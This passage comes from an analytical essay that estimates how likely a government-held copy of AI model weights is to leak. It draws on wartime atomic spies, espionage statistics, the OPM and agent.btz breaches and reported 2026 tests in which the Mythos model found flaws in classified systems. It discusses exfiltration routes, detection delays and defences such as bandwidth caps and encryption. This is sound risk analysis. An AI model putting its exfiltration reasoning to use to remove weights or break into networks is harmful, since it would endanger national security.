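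Manhattan Project security officers looked hard for leaks. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) quotes the project's official history, which lists more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people, most of them apparently accidental, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) calls the 100 cases "confirmed", but the history says "suspected". Officials thought they had stopped the spies in time. Aftergood's *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014) quotes a page written in 1944 claiming that quick action had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information".

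At least four people at Los Alamos were Soviet spies. The public learned of the physicist Klaus Fuchs and the soldier David Greenglass in 1950. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, report that the physicist Theodore Hall became publicly known as a spy only in 1995, when the US government released decrypted Soviet telegrams. They used declassified FBI files to identify the fourth, Oscar Seborer, an engineer whom the Army had posted to Los Alamos. A fifth spy, George Koval, worked at Oak Ridge and Dayton and became widely known in 2007, when Russia honoured him after his death.

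The table shows how many of these five spies were publicly known at each date. The last column is the Jeffreys estimate for Los Alamos alone, treated as one store kept for three years.

| Year | Newly known | Known in total | Known at Los Alamos | Estimated spies per year at Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | None | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1950 | Fuchs, Greenglass | 2 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 1995 | Hall | 3 | 3 | 1.17 |
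| 2007 | Koval | 4 | 3 | 1.17 |
| 2019 | Seborer | 5 | 4 | 1.50 |

An estimate made in 1946 would have been a ninth of the current one. The 95% upper bound would also have been too low, because it allows for chance but not for undiscovered thefts. With no known spies in three store-years, the bound would have been one spy a year, but four are now known from that period, or 1.3 a year.

An analyst in 1946 had some reasons to doubt a count of zero spies. The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (2023) describes a 1945 newspaper report, which mixed facts with falsehoods, about Clarence Hiskey, a Manhattan Project chemist who dealt with a Soviet intelligence officer. A Soviet code clerk who defected in Canada that year had also revealed that spies had penetrated the project. A later count could have been too high, because KGB officers' memoirs in the early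 1990s described another Los Alamos spy, "Perseus". Klehr and Haynes conclude that Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive.

The FBI knew about two of the spies long before the public did. It questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him, probably because a trial would have revealed that the United States could read the telegrams. It learned about Seborer from an informant in 1955, after he had moved to the Soviet bloc. Counting from 1945, the FBI discovered Hall after about six years and Seborer after ten, while the public learned about them after 50 and 74 years. Anyone estimating a leak rate from public records has to allow for the longer delays.

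Most of the damage may already be known even when the count of known spies is low. Los Alamos National Laboratory considers Fuchs by far the most damaging of its wartime spies, and he was one of the first two to become known.

The spies were also concentrated at Los Alamos, where the secret was. Five spies among 125,000 people over three years give a rate of about 15 per million person-years. Wellerstein's figure for Los Alamos covers contractors' employees but not soldiers such as Greenglass and Seborer, so this estimate assumes that 5,000 people worked there. Four spies then give a rate of about 300 per million person-years, or a 1.5% chance that a group of 50 people includes a spy in a given year. The rate today may well be lower, because the Soviet Union was a wartime ally and some Americans volunteered secrets to it out of sympathy.

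### How long American spies have lasted

The best public record of later spies comes from PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 Americans in the centre's database. The database includes people convicted of espionage or attempted espionage, and people whom prosecutors accused of spying but who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. It also includes people who defected, died or received immunity before trial, if the evidence against them was clear, and unregistered foreign agents who at least tried to pass on information.

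These criteria cover more than thefts of classified files. Of the spies who began in 1990 or later, 44% had no security clearance at the time. The other 37 or so came from a cleared population of four million over 26 years, a rate of about 0.36 per million person-years. That is seven times the rate of mass leaks among cleared people, and it has the same weakness.

| Began spying | People | Stopped before passing anything | Spied for five years or more |
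|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1979 | 68 | 6 (9%) | 25 (37%) |
| 1980 to 1989 | 74 | 29 (39%) | 19 (26%) |
| 1990 to 2015 | 67 | 19 (28%) | 12 (18%) |
| All | 209 | 54 (26%) | 56 (27%) |

The authorities stopped about a quarter of these known spies before they passed anything. The true share is probably lower, because the count includes everyone the authorities stopped but misses successful spies who were never discovered. If there were as many of those as the 155 known successful spies, the authorities stopped only 15%.

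Some of the fall in long spying careers, from 37% to 18%, which Herbig describes as heartening, would appear even if spies were lasting as long as before, because the data end in 2015. Nobody who began in 2012 could have spied for five years by then, and some who began in 2000 may still have been spying.

Three well-known spies each went uncaught for more than 15 years. John Walker, a Navy radioman who worked with codes, began spying for the Soviet Union in 1968, and the FBI arrested him in 1985. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, began in 1979 and was caught in February 2001. Ana Montes, who analysed Cuba for the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba until September 2001. Herbig dates her start to 1980, though other accounts say Cuba recruited her in 1984.

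The dates in Herbig's appendix give an average of about 5.3 years from the start of spying to arrest. Leaving out the people who passed nothing, most of whom were caught quickly, raises the average to about seven years. Eighteen people were arrested more than 20 years after they started spying.

Someone who steals model weights might go undetected for longer than these averages suggest, because a thief who delivers one file and stops gives investigators far fewer chances to catch him than a spy who keeps working. Walker kept meeting his handlers for 17 years and recruited his brother, his son and a friend, and each meeting or recruit could have exposed him.

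### Correcting for thefts not yet discovered

The simplest correction is to divide the number of known thefts by the share of all thefts that would be known by now. To find that share, suppose thefts happen at a steady rate over T years and the delay before discovery follows an exponential distribution with an average of d years. With an exponential delay, an undiscovered theft has the same chance of being discovered in the next year however old it is.

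A theft that happened u years ago has then come to light with probability 1 − exp(−u/d). With a steady rate, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and T, and averaging over that range gives

share known = 1 − (d/T) × (1 − exp(−T/d))

For ten years of thefts and an average delay of five years, the share is 1 − 0.5 × (1 − exp(−2)), or 57%. Ten known thefts therefore imply about 18 in total. The answer depends heavily on the delay:

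| Average delay, in years | Share known after ten years | Total thefts if ten are known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 11 |
| 2 | 80% | 12 |
| 5 | 57% | 18 |
| 10 | 37% | 27 |
| 20 | 21% | 47 |

Herbig's data allow a test of this correction. Sixty of the people on the list began spying between 1975 and 1984, and the authorities had caught 30 of them by the end of 1984. An analyst who knew of those 30 and divided by 57% would have estimated 53, much closer to 60 than the raw count.

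The test makes the method look a little better than it is. Herbig notes that many young servicemen tried to sell secrets in the 1980s and usually failed, and such people were easy to catch early. Probably fewer than half of the successful spies were therefore known by the end of 1984. The count of 60 may also still be incomplete.

Analysts can easily underestimate the average delay before a theft is discovered. An analyst with only ten years of records can't see delays longer than ten years, and can see long delays only for the oldest thefts. If the true average is five years, the thefts discovered within the ten years will have an average delay of only 2.4 years. With 2.4 in the formula, the analyst would estimate from ten known thefts that 13 had occurred, instead of 18. Taking the delay from an older group of cases is safer, because most of them have had time to come to light.

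Even then, the exponential distribution has too few very long delays. With an average of 5.3 years, it predicts that about five of Herbig's 209 people would go more than 20 years before arrest, but 18 did. Some spies are apparently much harder to catch than others, so a case that has stayed hidden for 15 years is less likely than a new one to come to light in the next year.

The correction matters most for short records, such as the 1.6 store-years at Los Alamos. If thefts by spies take five years to discover on average, only 14% of those in that period would have been discovered by now. For such thefts, the record therefore counts as only about 0.23 store-years, which raises the upper bound on their rate from almost 2 a year to 13.

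Late discovery also affects what an owner can do after a theft. If thefts take five years on average to discover, the chance of discovering one within two years is 33%. By the time the owner learns of a typical theft, the thief may have used the model for most of its useful life.

### Thefts that never come to light

The formula assumes that every theft eventually comes to light. If a share q never does, the total is

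total thefts = known thefts / (share known × (1 − q))

If ten thefts are known, and they make up 57% of the thefts that will ever be discovered, the total is 22 if a fifth of all thefts are never discovered, 35 if half are never discovered, and 176 if nine in ten are never discovered.

Analysts cannot estimate q from discovered cases alone. Suppose one country had 18 thefts, all of which will eventually be discovered, and another had 35, half of which never will be. After ten years, analysts in both countries would know of about ten thefts, with the same pattern of delays. To tell the two situations apart, they would need a second way of finding spies, because more cases of the same kind would not help.

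### Estimating hidden cases from overlapping lists

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. In a method called capture-recapture, they catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks. If a third of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

For spies, the two catches could be the people named by defectors and the people who appear in decrypted messages. Audits of computer logs could provide a third. If one source finds a people, another finds b, and m people are on both lists, then

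estimated total = a × b / m

Suppose defectors name 40 spies, decrypted messages reveal 30, and 12 appear in both groups. The defectors knew of 12 of the 30 spies in the messages, or 40%. If they knew of 40% of all spies, there are 100 in total. The two sources together reveal 58, so 42 are still hidden.

The method needs a reasonable number of cases, and there are too few known thefts of hacking tools for it to work. If one source finds four thefts and another finds three, an overlap of two gives an estimated total of six, while an overlap of one gives twelve. With no overlap, the formula gives no finite estimate.

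It also assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that a spy on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. In practice, investigators use one source to get more out of another. In the late 1940s an FBI agent, Robert Lamphere, gave American codebreakers information that helped them identify the people behind the cover names in Soviet telegrams. The telegrams led investigators to Fuchs, whose information led them to his courier, Harry Gold. Gold helped them find Greenglass, who implicated his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

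Such help increases the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there really are 100 spies, but investigators use the defectors' names to search the messages, raising the overlap from 12 to 20. The estimate falls to 60. The two sources have now found 50 people between them, so the analyst concludes that only ten spies are still hidden, when the true number is 50.

The estimate is also too low when some spies are easier to catch than others, even if the investigators never talk to each other. Suppose 100 spies are careless and 100 are careful, and each source finds 60% of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. Each source then finds 65 people, about 36 of whom are on both lists, which gives an estimate of 117 spies instead of 200. That is roughly the number of careless spies, so the estimate leaves out most of the careful ones, who are the greater worry.

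The estimate can also be too high. Defectors from one Soviet service might know only its own agents, while the readable messages might come from another service. If that cut the overlap in the first example to six, the estimate would be 200, twice the true number. An arrest can also make other spies harder to find. After the arrests of 1950, Seborer and his brother left the country, although neither was under investigation for espionage.

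The decrypted Soviet telegrams disproportionately exposed busy spies, who were mentioned in more messages. According to NSA's *Venona Story*, codebreakers could read 49% of the messages that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, but only 15% of those from 1943 and 1.8% of those from 1942. If each 1943 message had an independent 15% chance of being readable, a spy mentioned in ten of them had an 80% chance of appearing in the decrypts, compared with 15% for a spy mentioned once.

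Matching people across lists is also hard. In the late 1940s the FBI sent the codebreakers about 200 names to compare with the telegrams, and few of them appeared. Some real matches could have gone unnoticed, because the telegrams used cover names, which the KGB sometimes changed or gave to someone else, so one person could look like two. An estimate based on such a small overlap would imply that a great many spies were still hidden, and missed matches could make that estimate too high.

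According to a book excerpt published by Barnes & Noble, the telegrams identify 349 people in the United States with secret ties to Soviet intelligence, and defectors and confessions identified others. These could serve as two lists, but the sources depended on each other too heavily for the result to mean much. Seborer came to light in a third way, when a lawyer who had been his contact confided in an FBI informant.

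### What limits the correction

Anyone making this estimate should state the value of q they used and give results for several others, because the correction for unseen thefts depends heavily on it. Ten known thefts could mean 18 or 176, depending on q, so someone who wants a frightening estimate can choose a high value, and nobody can prove them wrong by pointing to a lack of evidence. Some kinds of evidence do count against very high values, however.

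A new source can rule out extreme estimates of the share of spies who are still unknown. Suppose nine in ten were unknown and a new defector named ten spies at random. About nine of the names should be new, and the chance that five or more were already known would be less than 0.2%. This argument is weaker if the new source tends to know the same careless spies as the old ones, but it would still be surprising if such sources kept naming known spies when nine in ten were unknown.

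Sources that became available after 1950, including decrypted telegrams, memoirs and FBI files, raised the number of known spies at Los Alamos from two to four. Those sources offered several chances to find many more, so a total of 40 is hard to believe, though five or six is still possible. According to the NSA history, the public may never learn more about the unread messages unless Russia opens the KGB's archives.

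Agencies could also look for hidden thefts directly. If auditors thoroughly checked 60 randomly chosen stores and found no sign of theft, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of stores with a theft would be 5%. If the audit caught only half of thefts, the bound would be 10%. Such an audit needs detailed logs, which the CIA lacked when it failed to notice its own loss for almost a year.

Checking for signs of use gives a weaker limit on how many leaks have gone unnoticed. A rival that had stolen many American models would probably behave visibly differently, but it took three years for anyone to publicly report Buckeye's use of NSA hacking tools.

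The correction must also be limited to thefts that could have stayed hidden. Of the four losses counted for five American holders of hacking tools from 2011 to 2026, two became known through publication, and there is little reason to think that other publications went unnoticed. The other two were quiet losses, the collections that Harold Martin and Nghia Pho took home. If quiet losses take an average of five years to discover, 70% of those over the 16 years would be known by now. The two known cases would then imply 2.9 quiet losses, or 4.9 losses in total. That raises an average holder's chance of a loss within three years from 15% to 18%. If half of all quiet losses are never discovered, the total is 7.7 and the chance is 26%.

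## Break-ins to government networks, classified and unclassified

Most of the thieves counted so far had authorised access, but foreign services also break into networks from outside. In one well-documented break-in to American government systems, hackers took files on more than 21 million people from an unclassified network. In another, a hostile program spread through two classified networks, but nobody has shown that it got any secrets out.

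### The theft of security-clearance files

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's central personnel department, kept the background checks on people who had applied for security clearances, which cover matters such as drug use, debts and mental health treatment. The *Cyber Aware Case Study* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, puts the loss from the break-in at OPM at background files on 21.5 million people, 4.2 million personnel files and 5.6 million people's fingerprints.

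Two intruders, or two teams, broke into the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Krebs on Security (2016) reports that OPM learned of the first on 20 March 2014, when the government's computer emergency team told it that data was leaving its network. Officials watched this intruder to find out what he wanted, and he took manuals describing the agency's systems. On 7 May, while they were still watching him, a second intruder logged in with a contractor's credentials. OPM expelled the first on 27 May and thought the problem was over. The second took the background files in July and August, the personnel files in December and the fingerprints in March 2015.

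The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) discovered the breach of its network on 15 April 2015, when a tool it had installed in December detected unusual encrypted traffic, according to FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015). By then the second intruder had been inside for 343 days, and the first background investigation files had been taken 286 days earlier. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the first known hostile access to July 2012, almost three years before the discovery.

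The House Oversight Committee's Republican majority concluded in *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) that OPM could have prevented the theft. It found that the agency's leaders had ignored repeated recommendations from its inspector general and misled the public about the damage. The report blamed "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*. It also found that the intruder could not have come back if OPM had required a second proof of identity for remote logins, as it and other agencies had long been obliged to do. Investigators never fully established how the hackers first got in because OPM had recorded too little of its own traffic, a problem the CIA also had after its loss.

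The thefts of the background and personnel files should count as one loss. The official timeline that FCW obtained describes them as a single sustained operation, and the committee thought the two intruders were probably connected.

### The program on the classified networks

In October 2008 an NSA analyst noticed that a program on a classified military network was trying to send signals out. The program, agent.btz, spread by copying itself between computers and thumb drives. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, reports that it had infected SIPRNet, which carries secret material, and JWICS, which carries top-secret intelligence.

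Both networks are kept apart from the internet, although Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, notes that they have very thin connections to it. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, later said that until 2008 "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated", according to CHDS, a homeland security school.

Investigators collected thousands of thumb drives but never found the one that started the infection. Some officials thought somebody had used a drive at an internet café in Afghanistan and then plugged it into a classified machine. Lynn wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the program on a drive used at a base in the Middle East, but officers who had worked on the clean-up told Shachtman they weren't sure a government was behind it. The program was a variant of a worm that the security company Symantec had rated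 a very low risk, so getting onto a top-secret network did not take an advanced tool.

The clean-up, called Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months. Within about a day, the NSA found a way to make the program dormant, but technicians still had to take infected computers offline and wipe them. The Pentagon banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month, so nobody could be sure that every machine was clean.

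Agent.btz got into government networks, but officials told Nakashima they had no evidence that it ever reached its controllers or sent them secret documents. An officer told Shachtman that it was unclear whether any information got out.

### Which case belongs in the count

OPM's network was unclassified and connected to the internet, as were the systems hackers reached in the SolarWinds (2020) and Storm-0558 (2023) break-ins. A weight file on an isolated network is much harder to reach, so the OPM theft doesn't belong in a count of break-ins used to estimate the chance that such a file would leak.

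Including OPM's loss would also make the estimate depend on another guess, the number of civilian agencies. Adding it to the four losses at the five assumed American holders of hacking tools raises an average holder's chance of a loss within three years from 15% to 18%. But if OPM is counted, the other civilian agencies must be counted too. Assuming 20 of them (an invented number) over the same 16 years lowers the chance to 4%, which is too low because OPM was not the only civilian agency to suffer a break-in.

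The OPM theft is relevant to weights kept on a connected government system. The copy at Los Alamos may have spent about three months on a machine that was not yet on the classified network. An agency that tests models before release might also keep them on such a machine.

Agent.btz belongs in a count of entries to isolated networks. Treating the US military's classified networks as one system from 2000 to 2026, with agent.btz as the only known entry from outside, gives a Jeffreys estimate of 1.5/27, or 0.056 entries a year, which is about a 5% chance per year. However, Lynn wrote that the military had 15,000 networks and 7 million devices, according to NDTV. If each network counts separately, the chance for any one of them is about 0.0004% a year. Many of the 15,000 are unclassified, and the number of isolated ones is not public.

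The number of break-ins to count is uncertain too. Former American officials said in 2023 that Chinese hackers had broken into Japan's military networks, though a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *China Hacked Japan's Military Networks* (2023) doubted that they had reached an isolated network. Including Japan would also mean including the years in which other allies had no known break-in.

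### Getting in, reaching the file and getting it out

An outsider who wants the weights has to enter the network, reach the file and remove a copy. The chance that an attempt succeeds is

chance of a leak = chance of entry × chance of reaching the file once inside × chance of removing it once reached

If the three chances are 20%, 30% and 20% (all invented), multiplying them gives 1.2%. Halving any one of them halves the result, so a defender can start with whichever is easiest to halve. Doubling all three raises the result eightfold, to 9.6%.

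Removing the weights may be the hardest step in stealing them from an isolated network. A program there can't simply send a two-terabyte file over the internet, so somebody has to carry it out, knowingly or not. Suppose the file leaves on 64-gigabyte drives, one per trip, and each trip has a 5% chance of discovery. The full file needs 32 trips, and the chance that all of them succeed is 19%. If the file is compressed sixteenfold, it needs only two trips, and the chance that both succeed is 90%.

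The record is too thin to show how often a break-in leads to the removal of data, since it contains only one break-in, with no known removal. The Jeffreys method estimates a share by adding a half to the number of successes and one to the number of trials, which here gives 0.5/2, or 25%. The 95% range runs from under 0.1% to 85%.

The formula works only if each chance is measured among attempts that got through the earlier steps. Testing each defence separately and multiplying the results ignores differences between attackers. Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts, 900 are weak, with a 10% chance of getting through each step, and 100 are strong, with a 90% chance.

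| Stage | Weak attempts left | Strong attempts left | Share of all attempts that pass this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 100 | not applicable |
| Entered the network | 90 | 90 | 18% |
| Reached the file | 9 | 81 | 50% |
| Removed a copy | 0.9 | 72.9 | 82% |

About 7.4% of attempts get past all three defences. An analyst who tested each defence against the original mix of attackers would find an 18% success rate for each, multiply the three rates and get 0.6%. That is too low by a factor of nearly 13, because the attackers who get past the first defence are mostly the strong ones.

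Success at one step can also make the next one easier. A witness told the House committee that the stolen manuals would have helped an attacker find OPM's background files. Weak monitoring helps an attacker at every step, and a recruited insider could provide the way in, access to the files and a way to get them out. A single defence can also block more than one step. The military's ban on thumb drives, for example, closed one way into its networks and one way to take data out.

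The time between steps gives defenders a chance to intervene. OPM's second intruder was inside for 57 days before he started taking background files, and for 343 days before he was discovered. If the chance of discovery had been 1% a day, he would have had a 56% chance of lasting 57 days but only a 3% chance of lasting 343. OPM's chance of noticing him was therefore probably well below 1% a day, at least until it installed the new tool.

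### What the Mythos tests found

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all" of the government's classified systems within hours. He named General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, as his source. Twelve days later an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a more cautious account, saying that Mythos had found weaknesses within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The NSA declined to comment.

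*Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies ran the model against their own systems and that nobody has claimed an adversary compromised any of them. The test therefore does not count as a break-in.

A weakness is a mistake in a program or in how somebody has set it up. To exploit it, an attacker must reach the affected machine, have a method that works there and avoid setting off alarms. Many weaknesses are useless to attackers for that reason, but a model that quickly finds many of them is more likely to find one that an attacker can use. If each weakness has an independent 10% chance of being usable, the chance that at least one is usable is 27% with three weaknesses and 88% with 20. If a single safeguard blocks either all 20 or none, the chance stays at 10%.

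Because the agencies were testing their own networks, the results are mainly evidence about the second step, reaching the file from inside. They are weaker evidence about getting onto an isolated network from outside, or getting two terabytes off it. If a model like Mythos doubled only the chance of reaching the file, the invented 1.2% would rise to 2.4%, not the 9.6% that would result from doubling the chance of all three steps.

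Later official statements have been more general. By 23 June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, were warning that frontier AI could soon speed up both attack and defence, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In October the NSA and the FBI issued a joint advisory about hackers linked to the Chinese government who target sensitive data with a mix of hands-on and automated methods, though the automation need not involve AI (NSA, 2026).

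In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA, the White House's cyber director and the civilian cyberdefence agency CISA judged that recent AI advances were not "an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption now in use. They also called widespread use of AI, including by adversaries, "inevitable". Their reassurance is only about encryption, which a thief who gets into a machine running a model may not need to break.

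### Whether old rates still apply

A rate measured over decades averages over periods when attackers and defenders had different tools. One way to account for this is to give older years less weight. If the weight halves every five years, the 27 years since 2000 count as only 7.5, and agent.btz counts as 0.08 of an entry. The estimated rate of entry to classified networks rises from 0.056 to about 0.08 a year, but 86% of the new figure comes from the half an entry that the Jeffreys formula adds to the count. Discounting old evidence makes the estimate less certain without showing whether the rate has risen or fallen.

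The case for a higher rate is that attackers will have similar models, if they don't already. Finley reports that more than 100 security experts and executives told the government in June that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They were arguing against restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down Mythos's advantage, but many of them regularly used other models for the same work.

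Isolated networks also run ordinary software and have the same flaws. In November 2026 one of the NSA's classified communications networks went down, and the director of national intelligence linked the outage to work on fixing PHP, a programming language that many websites use (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*). Outages like that give agencies a reason to put off fixing software flaws, which leaves attackers more time to exploit them.

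The rate may be lower because defenders had the model early. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that by April 2026 more than 40 organisations were testing Mythos and securing their systems, and that the NSA was also using it. CISA got full access in June, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), although parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 that month. Defenders can search their own systems without having to hide as an intruder does, and once they fix a flaw, no attacker can use it on that system. AI could also monitor the logs, which might have shortened the 343 days at OPM.

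Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, but defenders benefit only after it is fixed, so the yearly rate could plausibly rise for a time and then fall. The table uses invented yearly rates and adds them up, as in Grimes' corrected formula, to get the chance over three years.

| How the rate changes | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Chance in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 14% |
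| Doubles every year | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 30% |
| Halves every year | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 8% |
| Starts at three times the old rate, then falls | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 20% |

In the last row, most of the risk falls in the first year. An agency that waited a year before taking its copy would face a 7% chance of a leak over the remaining two years, compared with 20% over all three.

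## Which past cases resemble a file of model weights

None of the losses described so far involved model weights, so an estimate for a government-held copy depends heavily on which kind of secret is used to set the leak rate. The table compares the main cases with the copy at Los Alamos, whose size and headcount are guesses.

| Case | Asset and size | People able to copy it | Value to a rival state | Route out | Who noticed |
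|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, 2016 | Backups of hacking tools and a wiki, probably about a terabyte | From a handful to about 180 | High until companies fix the flaws | An administrator copied them; device unknown | WikiLeaks' readers, and so the CIA |
| Martin, NSA, to 2016 | Up to 50 terabytes, not all of it classified | Unknown | High | Carried home | The FBI, after messages from his Twitter account |
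| Pho, NSA, to 2015 | A large collection of hacking tools | Unknown | High | Carried home | Not public |
| Shadow Brokers, by 2016 | Four sets of NSA files | Unknown | High | Unknown | The group announced it |
| Trenchant, 2022 to 2025 | Eight hacking tools | Unknown | High | Portable drive | The company, after a component went on sale abroad |
| Manning, 2010 | About 750,000 documents | Up to three million | Moderate | Discs | A former hacker she confided in |
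| Snowden, 2013 | Up to 1.5 million documents | About 1,000 | High | Probably thumb drives | Newspapers |
| Teixeira, 2022 to 2023 | Hundreds of documents | Unknown | High for some months | Posts to an online chat group | Outsiders who saw the documents |
| Wartime Los Alamos | Bomb designs, on paper and in people's heads | Some of about 5,000 | Very high | Meetings with couriers | Codebreakers and informants, years later |
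| OPM, 2014 to 2015 | Files on 21.5 million people | Not an insider theft | High | Over the internet | OPM's monitoring tool |
| Agent.btz, 2008 | No known loss | Not an insider theft | Not applicable | None known | An NSA analyst |
| Weights at Los Alamos | Perhaps one to two terabytes | Perhaps 50 | High until better models appear | Most likely a drive | Not applicable |

### What the losses have in common

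Insiders caused eight of the ten losses. The other two are the theft from OPM and the loss of the Shadow Brokers' files, whose source nobody has established.

No public evidence shows that an owner's monitoring caught any of the eight insiders copying files. Most were discovered because the material turned up somewhere it shouldn't have been or because someone talked. The two cases that defenders found through their own monitoring, OPM and agent.btz, both involved hostile software that produced unusual network traffic, while an insider's copying can look like ordinary work.

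The large size of a data collection has not reliably protected it from theft. Schulte and Martin both stole large collections, though size may have helped to protect the CIA's Gold folder of finished tools.

The table is much less useful for identifying what makes a loss likely, because all but one of its past cases are losses. Three million people could use Manning's network and about 180 could use the CIA's, and both leaked, but the number of users could still matter. To find out, one would need to know about similar stores that didn't leak, and it is hard to decide which stores count as similar.

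### One copy, many rates

The copy at Los Alamos fits three reference classes, each with a different leak rate. It is a store of valuable digital files at an American agency, a file that about 50 cleared people might be able to copy, and a secret on an isolated network.

| Reference class | What the rate counts | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA, 2011 to 2026 | Any loss of hacking tools | 19% |
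| Five American agencies, 2011 to 2026 | Any loss of hacking tools | 5.4% |
| The same five agencies | Losses of hacking tools through insiders | 4.3% |
| 50 people at wartime Los Alamos | Spies | 1.5% |
| The US military's classified networks | Break-ins that remove data | 1.3% |
| 50 administrators at American agencies | Thefts like Snowden's and Schulte's | 0.04% |
| 50 cleared people of any sort | Mass leaks of documents | 0.0003% |

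Several rows depend on earlier assumptions, such as five agencies with hacking tools and 20,000 administrators. Better figures would narrow the range but not remove it. The highest chance is more than 50,000 times the lowest, and the copy belongs to every class except the NSA's and the wartime one, which are included because they closely resemble it.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) illustrates it with John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis). His chance of living to 61 depends on whether we use the survival rate for 50-year-old Englishmen, for people with consumption, or for 50-year-old Englishmen with consumption. If we kept adding facts about him until the class contained only John Smith, the rate would be either 0 or 1, depending on whether he reached 61, and would be no use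 for estimating his chance beforehand.

Many philosophers had treated this as a flaw in frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens within a class. Hájek argues that the other main accounts of probability have the same problem, except for versions too thin to guide what we believe or do. He thinks accepting that probabilities are always conditional solves part of it. A leak has one probability given that the copy is like a store of hacking tools and another given that 50 cleared people can reach it, and neither is the "real" one. But he concedes that this doesn't tell us which probability to act on, so an agency deciding whether to take a copy would still have to choose one.

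*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not a problem. If probabilities are just a model's predictions, two classes with different rates are two models that disagree, like two weather forecasts. That seems right, but we can check weather forecasts against thousands of days of weather, and there are no known thefts of government-held weights to check these rates against. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* has a similar limit, since it argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making a great many predictions at once but can't solve it for a single case.

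The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For weights, the narrowest class is frontier models on isolated government networks, which has only 1.6 known store-years and no known leaks. The class with the best statistics is all cleared people, but most of them could never have copied anything like a weight file. The classes in between are more useful, and the choice among them depends on how weights differ from the secrets in each.

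### How weights differ from other secrets

A weight file is easy to copy for anyone who can reach it directly. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) calls copying terabytes of weights trivial for someone with "unthrottled access". But the file's size also suggests a defence, because users need only the model's text, which takes up much less space. If 5,000 people each received 20 answers of 5 kilobytes a day, the total would be half a gigabyte, so the laboratory could limit all outgoing traffic to one gigabyte a day without inconveniencing anyone. At that speed a two-terabyte file would take about five and a half years to leave, and a copy compressed sixteenfold would take about four months. An agency can't protect a two-page document this way because the document is too small. The limit also wouldn't stop someone from copying the weights onto a drive and carrying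 it out.

The wartime spies are a poorer guide than they first appear, because a physicist could describe a bomb design from memory but nobody can memorise weights. In his essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner distinguishes weights from the methods used to train a model, which he thinks a rival could obtain by recruiting someone who knows them. An agency that holds only the weights may not know those methods, in which case it couldn't leak them.

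Encryption could make a bigger difference. Without the key, a thief would have had no use for the drives in OpenAI's briefcases if they were encrypted, and the same would be true of a forgotten backup, which is what Schulte took from the CIA. Under the definition of a leak used here, stealing an encrypted file doesn't count unless the thief also gets the key. But the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the staff who operate it may be able to reach both the file and the key. A common type of key can be written in 64 characters, which fit on a slip of paper. Special hardware can keep decrypted weights away from administrators, though Situational Awareness lists it among the protections that still need technical advances.

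The cost of the hardware needed to run a model may deter an administrator from stealing the weights if they have no buyer and don't want to publish them, but not if a foreign intelligence service has recruited them.

Finally, a stolen weight file is nearly worthless unless it is complete, and one complete copy gives away the whole model. Catching John Walker after one year instead of 17 would have protected most of the Navy codes he sold, but catching a thief a day after they deliver a weight file could at most protect the next model. The estimate should therefore count each completed bulk theft in full, even if the thief was caught soon afterwards.

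Hacking tools are the closest match to model weights in most respects. They are digital files that technical staff keep in bulk on closed networks and that foreign states want. Their leak rate is probably still somewhat too high for weights, because it includes partial losses and few collections of hacking tools seem to have had strong encryption or limits on copying.

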